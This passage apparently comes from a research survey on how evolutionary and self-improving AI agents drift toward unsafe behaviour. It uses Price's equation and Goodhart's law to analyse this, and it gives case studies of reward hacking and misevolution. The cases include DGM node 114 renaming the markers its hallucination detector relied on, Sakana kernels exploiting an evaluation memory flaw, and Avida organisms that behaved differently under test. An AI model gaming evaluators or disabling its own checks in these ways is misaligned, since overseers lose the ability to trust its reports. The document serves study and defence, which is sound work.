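The first sum on the right equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, the change due to selection. It is positive when variants with the trait leave more children than average. The second sum equals E(w·Δz)/w̄ and covers everything else, mainly changes that mutation and crossover make during copying. An unsafe trait becomes more common when the two sums total more than zero.

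Researchers in evolutionary computation have used Price's equation to study their own algorithms. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, pointed out that a popular explanation of why genetic algorithms work relied on an unstated assumption that fitter parents have fitter children. The equation makes that assumption explicit, so it can be checked. A reanalysis by He supports the assumption for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). A 10-point difference between two parents' benchmark scores predicted a difference of about 6.5 points between their children's scores.

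The equation can also give early warning. Langdon and Poli found in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem* that the covariance between gene frequency and fitness in the first few generations could predict the course of genetic-programming runs. A team could track safety in the same way by recording each parent's violations and number of children, even if safety plays no part in selection. A positive covariance between the two would show the team that the search was spreading unsafe behaviour while that behaviour was still uncommon.

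In genetic programming, evolved programs tend to grow longer. Engineers can hold their average length steady by penalising length with a weight equal to the covariance of length and fitness divided by the variance of length. The same calculation works for violations. For the five coding agents A to E compared earlier, the covariance of performance and violation is 0.0045 and the variance of violation is 0.0027, so the weight is about 1.7. Above that weight, selection lowers the average violation, assuming each agent's number of children is proportional to its penalised score. But with a weight of 2 or 3, B still ranks first, although it takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of tests.

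This is a general weakness of Price's equation as a guide to searches, since it tracks averages while engineers usually want the best variant. Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004), in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, split the second term into separate contributions from crossover and mutation, then measured them on a 30-variable test function. With one kind of mutation, both operators barely changed fitness on average, and selection seemed to account for all the improvement. But crossover's effects varied widely, and the occasional exceptional child kept the search improving. The team's follow-up, *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, therefore applies the equation to the upper tail of the population. For safety, this means that a sample of typical edits, all harmless, is weak evidence about the rare edits that selection will copy.

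### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose 10 of 100 coding agents use a shortcut, such as skipping a permission check, and leave an average of 1.5 children each, while the other 90 leave one each. If children inherit their parents' behaviour, the shortcut's share of the population rises in one generation from 10 per cent to 15 out of 105, or 14.3 per cent.

In the Price equation, w̄ is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.10 = 0.045. Dividing 0.045 by 1.05 gives a rise of 0.043, which matches. The second term is zero because every child inherits its parent's behaviour.

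If the advantage stays the same, each generation multiplies the ratio of agents with the shortcut to agents without it by 1.5. The share of agents with the shortcut rises from 14.3 per cent to 20, 27, 36 and 46, then passes half in the sixth generation, at 56 per cent. An advantage of 1.5 is not extreme. In tournaments between two randomly drawn agents, if those with the shortcut always beat those without it, the advantage would start at about 2.1, however small the difference in score.

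A fitness cost reverses the result, and so does a gate that catches enough of the agents with the shortcut before they reproduce.

| Situation | Children relative to agents without the shortcut | Share after 1 generation (%) | Share after 6 generations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.5 | 14.3 | 55.9 |
| Gate catches 30 per cent of carriers | 1.05 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| Penalty turns the advantage into a cost | 0.8 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
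| Gate catches 90 per cent of carriers | 0.15 | 1.6 | Under 0.001 |

The shortcut stops spreading only if the gate catches at least one in three of the variants that carry it. If the gate catches 30 per cent, the shortcut spreads more slowly but still reaches half the population after 46 generations.

Imperfect copying can also limit the shortcut's spread. If mutation removes the shortcut from 20 per cent of its carriers' children and never creates it, its share of the population stops rising at 40 per cent. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes such an equilibrium as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. If mutation removes the shortcut from more than a third of its carriers' children, it dies out.

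### Four routes to an unsafe population

The shortcut may raise the score directly. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator may keep favouring unsafe updates if it rewards finished tasks but overlooks permission violations. They add that a biased evaluator can distort selection even if it never changes. If engineers delete the shortcut from one agent, that agent's score drops, and any descendant that rediscovers the shortcut regains the advantage. The engineers therefore have to change what the evaluator rewards or block the shortcut.

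An unsafe trait can also spread as a side effect of a useful one. Suppose one edit gives an agent a faster way to change files and also drops the step where it asks before deleting them. Skipping the question doesn't raise the score, but it spreads along with the faster editing. The covariance between skipping the question and the score is the same as if skipping it had caused the improvement, so the Price equation can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Engineers can test this by restoring the question. If the agent scores just as well, the unsafe trait wasn't contributing to the score, and requiring the question won't lower performance.

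A population can lose a safe habit without selection against it if no test measures the habit. The covariance is then zero on average, and the outcome depends on how reliably the habit is copied. Suppose every agent starts with the habit of asking, and each generation's edit has a 2 per cent chance of destroying it and almost no chance of restoring it. After 40 generations, about 45 per cent of agents would still have the habit.

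Testing for the habit limits the loss, but selection has to be strong compared with the rate at which editing removes the habit. If agents without it leave 10 per cent fewer offspring, their share levels off at 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. If they leave half as many, it levels off at 4 per cent. Only rejecting all of them lowers their share to 2 per cent, the proportion that lose the habit in each round of editing.

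Selection can also favour variants that pass the safety test without being safe. The gate that caught 90 per cent of carriers was very effective in the table, but the calculation assumed that a carrier's children were as likely to be caught as any other carrier. Suppose that one-tenth of the carriers use a form of the shortcut that the gate can never detect, and that their children inherit it. The gate removes all the other carriers at once, so only the undetectable form remains. This form starts at about 1 per cent of the remaining agents, has the full advantage of 1.5, and passes half of the population in the twelfth generation. The gate has delayed the takeover by six generations.

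To predict how a gate will affect a long search, engineers need to know both its overall detection rate and whether its mistakes are random or inherited. Repeating the same test helps with random mistakes, but inherited ones require a different kind of test.

### Larger searches find rarer exploits

An exploit has to appear before selection can spread it. If it arises independently in 0.1 per cent of new variants, the chance that it appears at least once among n variants is

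1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an exploit arises once in a thousand variants on average, a search of 80 variants, the number of iterations in DGM's main runs, has a 7.7 per cent chance of producing it at least once. A search of 10,000 variants has a 99.995 per cent chance and produces it ten times on average. Even an exploit that arises once in a million variants has a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing in an AlphaEvolve experiment that uses its full limit of 100,000 programs.

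Real variants are not independent, because they share ancestors and, in many searches, the same language model writes their mutations. If that model keeps producing the same few kinds of program, 10,000 variants may explore no more than a few hundred independent ones would. The model could also make one particular exploit much more common than 0.1 per cent.

Larger searches also need better gates. If a search produces ten exploits and the gate misses one in ten, it will admit one on average. If the search produces ten times as many variants, with exploits at the same rate, the gate can miss only one in a hundred to keep that average at one.

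An exploit that appears once may still die out by luck. In a large population where the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the line of a single carrier that leaves 1.5 children on average has about a 42 per cent chance of eventually dying out. An archive that never deletes anything removes much of this protection, because the first carrier remains available as a parent and the exploit has another chance to spread each time the outer loop draws from the archive.

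### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which grew out of a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In its simplest mathematical form, the measured score U is the sum of the true value V and an error N. (V stood for constraint violation in earlier sections.) The expected true value of a variant with score u is

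E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_N²)

where σ_V² and σ_N² are the variances of the true value and the error. The formula assumes that V and N are independent, normally distributed and zero on average.

If the true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5, the expected true value is 1/1.25, or 0.8, times the score. A variant that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is expected error. If the error varies as much as the true value, the expected true value is only 1.5. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for errors that raise the score.

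Under these assumptions, the result is disappointing but not dangerous, because a higher score still means a higher expected true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) draws the same conclusion for language models optimised against a learned reward. In its experiments, however, the true reward did not keep rising with the learned one, so either an assumption failed or another mechanism was at work. A higher expected V is also reassuring about safety only if V includes safety. If V is the number of tasks truly solved, the formula does not account for how the agent solved them.

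Independence is doubtful when variants can take shortcuts. An agent that skips the real work gains a large error in its favour and loses true value, so the two are negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow for this. If c is the covariance between true value and error, and both are normal, the multiplier for very high scores becomes

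(σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_N² + 2c)

They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the multiplier positive. If the error varies more, the multiplier can be negative. With σ_V² = 1, σ_N² = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a variant that scores 4 has an expected true value of −1. Selecting for high scores then lowers the expected true value, even though every distribution is normal.

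The other assumption, that errors follow a normal distribution, makes very large ones extremely rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that the usual story about inefficient but useful measures is too rosy because it relies on errors of this kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where large errors are much more common and tend to occur when the true value is low. Among variants that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

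(η/m)^(b−1)

where η and b set the scale and shape of the error distribution. With η = 1 and b = 3, variants that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for the whole population. Surprisingly, the true value falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, because of how the example links errors to low value. The distribution of errors alone therefore does not determine the damage.

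An exploit in an evaluator can produce this kind of reversal without an unusual distribution. Suppose variants without an exploit have normally distributed true values, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator measures them perfectly. One variant in 1,000 has an exploit that gives it a higher score than any variant without one, and its true value is 0 on average. The engineers keep the variant with the highest score.

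| Variants tested | Chance that the winner is an exploit (%) | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.995 | Almost 0 |

The winner of the largest search has the highest score but is worse than the winners of the smaller searches. A pilot run with 80 variants would usually find no exploit, so engineers could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a longer run would do better.

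### Objections

Selection can't spread a trait that no variant has. This follows from the Price equation, where the covariance between fitness and a trait is zero if every variant has the same value of that trait. Restricting the variation operator can therefore prevent unsafe traits from spreading, but only those an engineer can rule out in advance. An unrestricted operator that has produced no exploit so far may still produce one later.

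Language models also edit programs deliberately rather than mutating them blindly, and the Price equation accounts for this in its second term. A model that recognised and removed shortcuts could shift that term enough to stop them from spreading. In the earlier example, it would have to remove the shortcut from more than a third of its carriers' children. But the same understanding could also help a model find weaknesses in the evaluator faster than random mutation would. The evidence on whether agents' edits fix what they are meant to fix is mixed, and the DGM logs show no sign that they do, so it would be unwise to rely on the model to remove shortcuts.

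A third objection is that many searches are too short for anything to take over. An exploit that starts in one variant out of 1,000, with an advantage of 1.5, needs 18 generations to reach half the population. Eighty iterations of DGM may not contain any lineage that long, because the iterations are spread over many branches. This is a good reason to doubt that whole populations will turn unsafe in short runs. Short runs offer less protection to users of the result, because most searches deliver one variant, and a variant with an exploit only has to appear once and score highest to be chosen. Engineers may then start the next search from that variant, so every variant in the new search would have the exploit from the beginning.

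Selection can also favour safety. A safe habit that gave a variant 1.5 times as many children would spread as fast as the shortcut did, and the safety gains in AgentBreeder and Harmony Harness show that selection does not inherently work against safety. But selection acts only on the measured part of safety, which is why Harmony Harness gained less on kinds of vulnerability that its search had not tested. And once every variant clears a pass mark, mutation can reduce any margin above it until variants begin to fail again.

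Some critics think the Price equation explains nothing. Frank recounts that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, but values it for separating selection from everything else. He also accepts that following a population over several generations requires further assumptions. The criticism does apply here, because the equation cannot show that unsafe traits raise fitness in any real search. The shortcut reached 56 per cent only because we assumed that its advantage would stay at 1.5. Whether it has an advantage, and how large, depends on the evaluator.

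## Variants that exploited their evaluators

Since the 1990s, researchers have reported many variants that scored well because the evaluator measured something slightly different from what its designers wanted.

### Creatures that fell over and organisms that stopped copying

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would find ways to walk. The evaluator measured each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault that carried them further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

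*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and a more troubling one about a test that resembles a safety gate. Charles Ofria was using Avida, a system in which short programs, called organisms, copy themselves. Organisms that also perform certain computing tasks run faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, without improvements in replication confusing the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

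Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

He changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of surviving the test, and the survivors replicated faster afterwards.

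More tests per mutant would not have solved this. An organism that performs the task half the time would get through ten independent tests without performing it only once in 1,024 attempts, but one that performs it 5 per cent of the time would do so in about 60 per cent of attempts. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage as the organisms ran, instead of relying on the test environment, and deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

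These organisms are tiny programs with no concept of being tested. The gate removed those that replicated quickly in the test, while the normal environment favoured those that replicated quickly outside it. These two selection pressures were enough to make the organisms behave differently in testing and in use.

### GenProg's passing patches

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software, and its fitness function counts how many tests a patched program passes. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted those files when it ran, and with the answers missing, the test code gave every variant in the population a perfect score. The researchers found the cause by inspecting the winning programs, which were still clearly broken. In another experiment, the tests for a sorting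 program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

Lehman and colleagues add that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all these cases. GenProg's developers had also reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, but most of the patches did not hold up. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined all 414 published patches. Only 110 gave the right outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed, and only 5 of those, for two defects, were correct.

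The 304 patches that failed had originally passed because of faults in the testing code of two projects. One was the programming language PHP, whose test script was itself written in PHP. GenProg ran that script with the patched version of PHP it was judging and counted a crash of the script as a pass. The other was libtiff, an image library, where 73 of the 78 tests checked only that the program ended without reporting an error.

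Of the 110 patches that actually passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or making the program return or exit early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature satisfied every test. Some patches removed security checks this way. In libtiff, a check for oversized numbers sometimes fired when it shouldn't. The tests included such a case but none that needed the check, so the patches that deleted it passed, even though they reopened a hole that would let a remote attacker run code.

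Qi's team did the same analysis for two related repair systems.

| System | Patches examined | Passed the tests when run correctly | Correct | Passed but only deleted functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

(A few patches that only delete functionality could also be correct, so the last two columns may overlap.)

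RSRepair searches at random instead of evolving patches, and its results follow the same pattern. The weakness was therefore in the tests, and any search that kept whatever passed them would have exploited it. To show this, Qi's team built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

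The team also corrected the testing code, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After the team added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have written a correct patch. Another repair system could produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's operators could make only 3 of those patches. If a search can't reach a correct solution, only exploits can get a top score, and with a better evaluator no variant will.

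### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Variants have also exploited their evaluators in systems that use language models. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. The kernels were meant to speed up neural-network operations written in PyTorch, a popular software library. The evaluator checked that each kernel's output matched that of the original operation, then timed the kernel. According to Import AI (2025), the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

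Outside users who tried the kernels could not confirm these figures, and one of them found that some kernels were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a later correction in which the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised and made the evaluation code stricter.

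The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark on which Sakana had tested its kernels, describes a common exploit that fits this account. The kernel does no work, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier result, which it accepts as the kernel's own. An evaluator that selects for speed is especially vulnerable, because a kernel that does no work is faster than any real one. Only the correctness check stopped selection from favouring such kernels, so a single flaw in it could let them rank highest.

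A revised paper from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It introduces a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests kernels under more varied conditions. Other researchers have had to screen the original archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) selected the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and that neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch.

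### The agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, produced its best-known case of objective hacking in an experiment meant to make it more honest. When its context contained a long log of earlier work, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these false records became part of the agent's context, so it then treated its code as tested.

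Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 150 iterations to evolve an agent without this fault. They scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invented results in one task would probably do so in others. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented tool use. An agent with such a log could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in all its calls to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

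The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, so that the evaluator could detect invented tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the evaluator counted a hallucination. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself and told it not to change the markers.

Node 96, one of two agents that stood out, scored 1.67, the average of, for example, 2, 2 and 1. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the model's text if no tool had run. This can keep a false result from misleading later steps, although the model may still invent it. Zhang's team count node 96 as a partial solution without objective hacking. The distinction between a solution and hacking is fine here, because deleting invented text also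 deletes the evidence the detector uses.

Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the markers that the detector looked for with differently named entries, so the detector found nothing even though the agent still invented tool results. A comment in the code described the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, and a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might have approved it as routine tidying.

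The researchers noticed because DGM's archive records every change in a lineage, so they could read the edit that had produced the perfect score. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect but preventing such attempts needs more work. An obvious improvement would be to have a separate process run the tools and write the markers, because in this experiment the agent could edit the code that wrote them.

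Hiding the checking functions from the agent seems to have reduced objective hacking, but it clearly didn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues found hacking more frequent when the agent could see the functions, though they give no rates. The case does not establish that the agent meant to defeat the detector. It could not see the detector's code, so it may have removed the markers in an ordinary clean-up, or the instruction to leave them alone may have revealed that they mattered. The edit raised the agent's score either way, so if the team had deployed the highest-scoring agent, it would have chosen the one that had disabled the test.

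### What the cases share

In each case, the evaluator checked a condition that was weaker than the goal and easier to meet. For example, a variant could pass by falling instead of walking, or by deleting a feature instead of repairing it. Several evaluators also depended on something the variant could change. GenProg's variants could delete the answer files or alter the PHP program that ran the tests, and DGM's agents could rewrite the log that the detector read.

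The exploits looked like successes when judged by score, so people found them by reading the code, watching the behaviour or noticing suspiciously good results. The first repair was often incomplete. Ofria needed three versions of his test, and GenProg produced new wrong patches after the first round of corrections.

Such cases prove that exploits happen, but they can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32, some of which are about bugs in simulators or unexpected similarities to biology. Nobody knows how many searches those stories came from. Researchers had no reason to submit a search in which nothing odd happened, which would make exploits look more common than they are. But they also couldn't submit exploits that nobody noticed, which would make exploits look rarer. Measuring the rate requires checking every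 run in a defined set, including those that seemed to go well.

### Measured rates

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 evolutionary runs, running each of three search methods 40 times on each of five tasks. GPT-5 mini wrote the programs, and each run lasted 200 iterations. They then checked whether each run's best program had actually performed its task.

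| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| | A plan that misreported its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | A server that answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
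| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The exploit rate ranges from zero to 18 per cent across tasks, with the same model and the same three search methods. The two tasks with no exploits are the ones whose evaluators validate the program's output. This is good evidence that the rate depends mainly on the evaluator, so a single figure for evolutionary search as a whole would not be very informative.

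Even a low rate of exploits matters when developers keep the best of several runs. In the transaction task, only 2.5 per cent of runs ended in an exploit, but the exploit scored 21,277, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400. One search method appeared to beat independently sampled programs by a factor of 5.06, but the factor fell to 1.02 after Oved's team removed the exploits.

The exploit also spread through the archive, as selection theory predicts. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and over a third of all candidates received the score it produces.

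The table understates how often exploits arose, because it counts only those that won a run. The results also depend on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning transaction schedules they checked was an exploit, though three of the data-transfer plans had misreported prices. Both models date from 2025, and a stronger one might find more exploits or avoid them.

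*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports much higher rates from thousands of runs with three frontier models. Its agents repeatedly improved a piece of code using public evaluation tasks, and the researchers then tested the code on tasks the agents never saw. On KernelBench, 73.8 per cent of optimisations improved results on the public tasks but not on the hidden ones. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8 per cent.

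This definition is far broader than Oved's. It covers both a kernel that skips its work and a legitimate change that happens to help only on the public tasks. The two sets of figures therefore don't conflict, but they shouldn't be substituted for each other. The trend over time is probably more informative than the level. The share of cases that met the definition rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8 per cent after 100. We would expect this rise if real improvements run out sooner than test-specific ones.

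### Countermeasures

Many of these exploits would have failed a simple check that the program had done the whole job. In the request-scheduling task, the logs already recorded how many requests succeeded, so Oved's team could exclude the 22 bad winners without running anything. For transactions, they had to rerun the programs, and they recommend recording how much of the job each candidate completes during the search. The misreported prices were harder to catch. The simulator calculated each price from network data that the program had supplied, so a repeat run gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the original network exposed the error.

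A check can omit a property that its designers took for granted. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which stored data a language model should discard when its memory budget is full. The evaluator did not check whether the data a program kept fit the budget, so a program that did nothing could score well.

The same project later had a different kind of exploit. The project used OpenEvolve, the open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, and marked which block of code the search could edit. At iteration 1,264, the best program had changed code outside that block. OpenEvolve does not enforce the markers when a model submits its change as a search-and-replace edit, and its default prompt doesn't mention them. The researchers discarded that program and reported one from iteration 1,073 instead.

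*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that objective hacking was more frequent and more subtle when models could rewrite whole files than when they made limited edits. In one example, a program was evolved to share work evenly between the "experts" that make up some language models. It scored very well on balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts no weight. In another, a missing memory limit raised an error that should have stopped the program, but the generated code caught the error and continued without a limit. Limited edits make such changes less likely, but they protect the evaluator only if the software rejects edits outside the permitted code.

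In Vesper, a search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent inspects every program that passes the evaluator and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. The system bars flagged programs from becoming parents, so an exploit can pass to later programs only if the agent misses it.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents opportunities to cheat, provides some evidence that such judges work. It found that a language-model judge was very effective in clear cases and that adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Less clear cases are harder. An edit like node 114's looks harmless unless the judge's input shows that a detector depends on the markers, so that input should include the evaluator's code as well as the candidate's.

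Asking an agent to criticise its own work has been less reliable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested prompting agents to review their changes, either at random or after a sudden jump in score. On KernelBench, the reviews lowered the rate of reward hacking by 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings. On ALE-Bench, they did not consistently reduce it, and in some settings they made it more common.

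## Safety lost over successive updates

An agent can also become less safe even if its evaluator has no flaws. Many agents improve by reusing what worked, which they save as notes, tools, workflows or training data. These records mostly describe how to finish a task and may leave out the conditions that made the method safe.

### How one workaround spreads

Suppose a permission check blocks a coding agent that is repairing a test server. The server holds no real data, so its owner lets the agent skip the check this once. The repair works, and the evaluator correctly records a success. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that stored this kind of workaround as a skill, and they trace the workaround into a workflow and a successor model.

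1. The agent saves the repair as a skill, a written procedure for later tasks. The skill includes skipping the check but leaves out the owner's permission.
2. Another update builds the skill into the standard repair workflow. Repairs to servers with customer data now skip the check too, and the agent never consults the original record.
3. Developers train a successor model on successful runs of the workflow. The model learns to skip the check even without the skill.

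If the agent had saved nothing, the workaround would have ended with the first task. After the third step, deleting the skill and the workflow is not enough, because the habit is also in the model's weights. A later update could also remove the security checks from the procedure that approves new skills, which would let in other unsafe skills. Lin and colleagues similarly find that harmful content can persist across updates after an attacker has lost access.

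### Four pathways to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term misevolution and tested for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They often report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the agent declines, and an attack success rate, the share it carries out. The two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because an agent can accept a request but fail to carry it out.

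Researchers tested systems that train on tasks they generate themselves, including Absolute Zero, in which a single model invents coding problems and solves them. Every model they tested became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. These included Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run of Absolute Zero, with tests every 10 steps. SEAgent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

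In a test of how memory affects safety, the coding agent SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on SWE-bench and saved strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of attacks against it rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Shao's team also gave seven leading models of the time histories of past actions and user feedback, then a request where repeating a successful action would be wrong. In one of the 40 cases, a medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all behaved unsafely in more than 60 per cent of cases, but none of the seven models did without a history. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the result doesn't measure how often agents would build up such misleading records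 on their own.

In a 100-round simulation of customer service, one agent behaved safely until about round 60, when its unsafe responses suddenly increased. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. Tests spaced far apart could easily miss a change this abrupt.

Each of the 25 tool tests had two tasks. In the first, the agent could write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. In the second, reusing the tool carelessly was dangerous. For example, the archive might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In 34.5 per cent of cases the stored tool was vulnerable, and in another 31.0 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting tools before storing them would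 therefore address only about half of the unsafe cases. The main results don't include a rate for agents without a stored tool, so we can't tell how much of the danger came from reuse.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, which searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. Over 20 iterations with Qwen2.5-72B, AFlow improved a workflow for programming problems, selecting on performance. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but its final step could select a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. In one case, it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

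Shao and colleagues then tried to restore safety with extra instructions. They told agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently, and they added an instruction to consider safety to AFlow's final step. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Before | After | With extra instructions | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28 |
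| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 38 |
| Memory: unsafe use of past successes | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 | 28 |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24 |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 20 |

The instructions are easy enough to add that they are worth including, but they did not undo most of the damage. A prompt worked better when agents had to decide whether to adopt outside software containing hidden malicious code. Telling Qwen3-235B to assess safety first raised its refusal rate from 7.28 to 69.0 per cent, though it still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

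### Unsafe behaviour after harmless tasks

SE-Agent's strategies also made its prompt longer, which could have affected its behaviour regardless of their content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents completed only harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and saved what they learned to memory while the model weights stayed fixed. When the agents later faced harmful requests, they retrieved up to three relevant items from memory.

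With a memory collected in advance, attack success rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three benchmarks. The researchers then let agents add to their memories as they worked. As a control, they replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on a benchmark of harmful browser tasks.

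| Model | No experience | Retrieved experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore explains nearly all of the increase. Zhao and colleagues argue that memories of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act, whether or not it should. GPT-4o became even less safe when it retrieved more of these harmless memories.

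Safety in the household simulation was measured every 20 steps. Attack success rose early, then levelled off above its starting point in all seven models. In longer runs of about 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

Some of this may be a gain in ability rather than a loss of caution. An agent that gets better at using websites will also complete more harmful tasks on them. The researchers examined cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that sometimes the memory had only fixed the format of the agent's output. This explained 0 to 17 per cent of browser cases, depending on the model, and 18 to 39 per cent of household cases. Many other cases involved generic procedures, which could also have made the agent more capable. The extra harm is real either way, but attack success alone doesn't measure how much less willing an agent has become to refuse.

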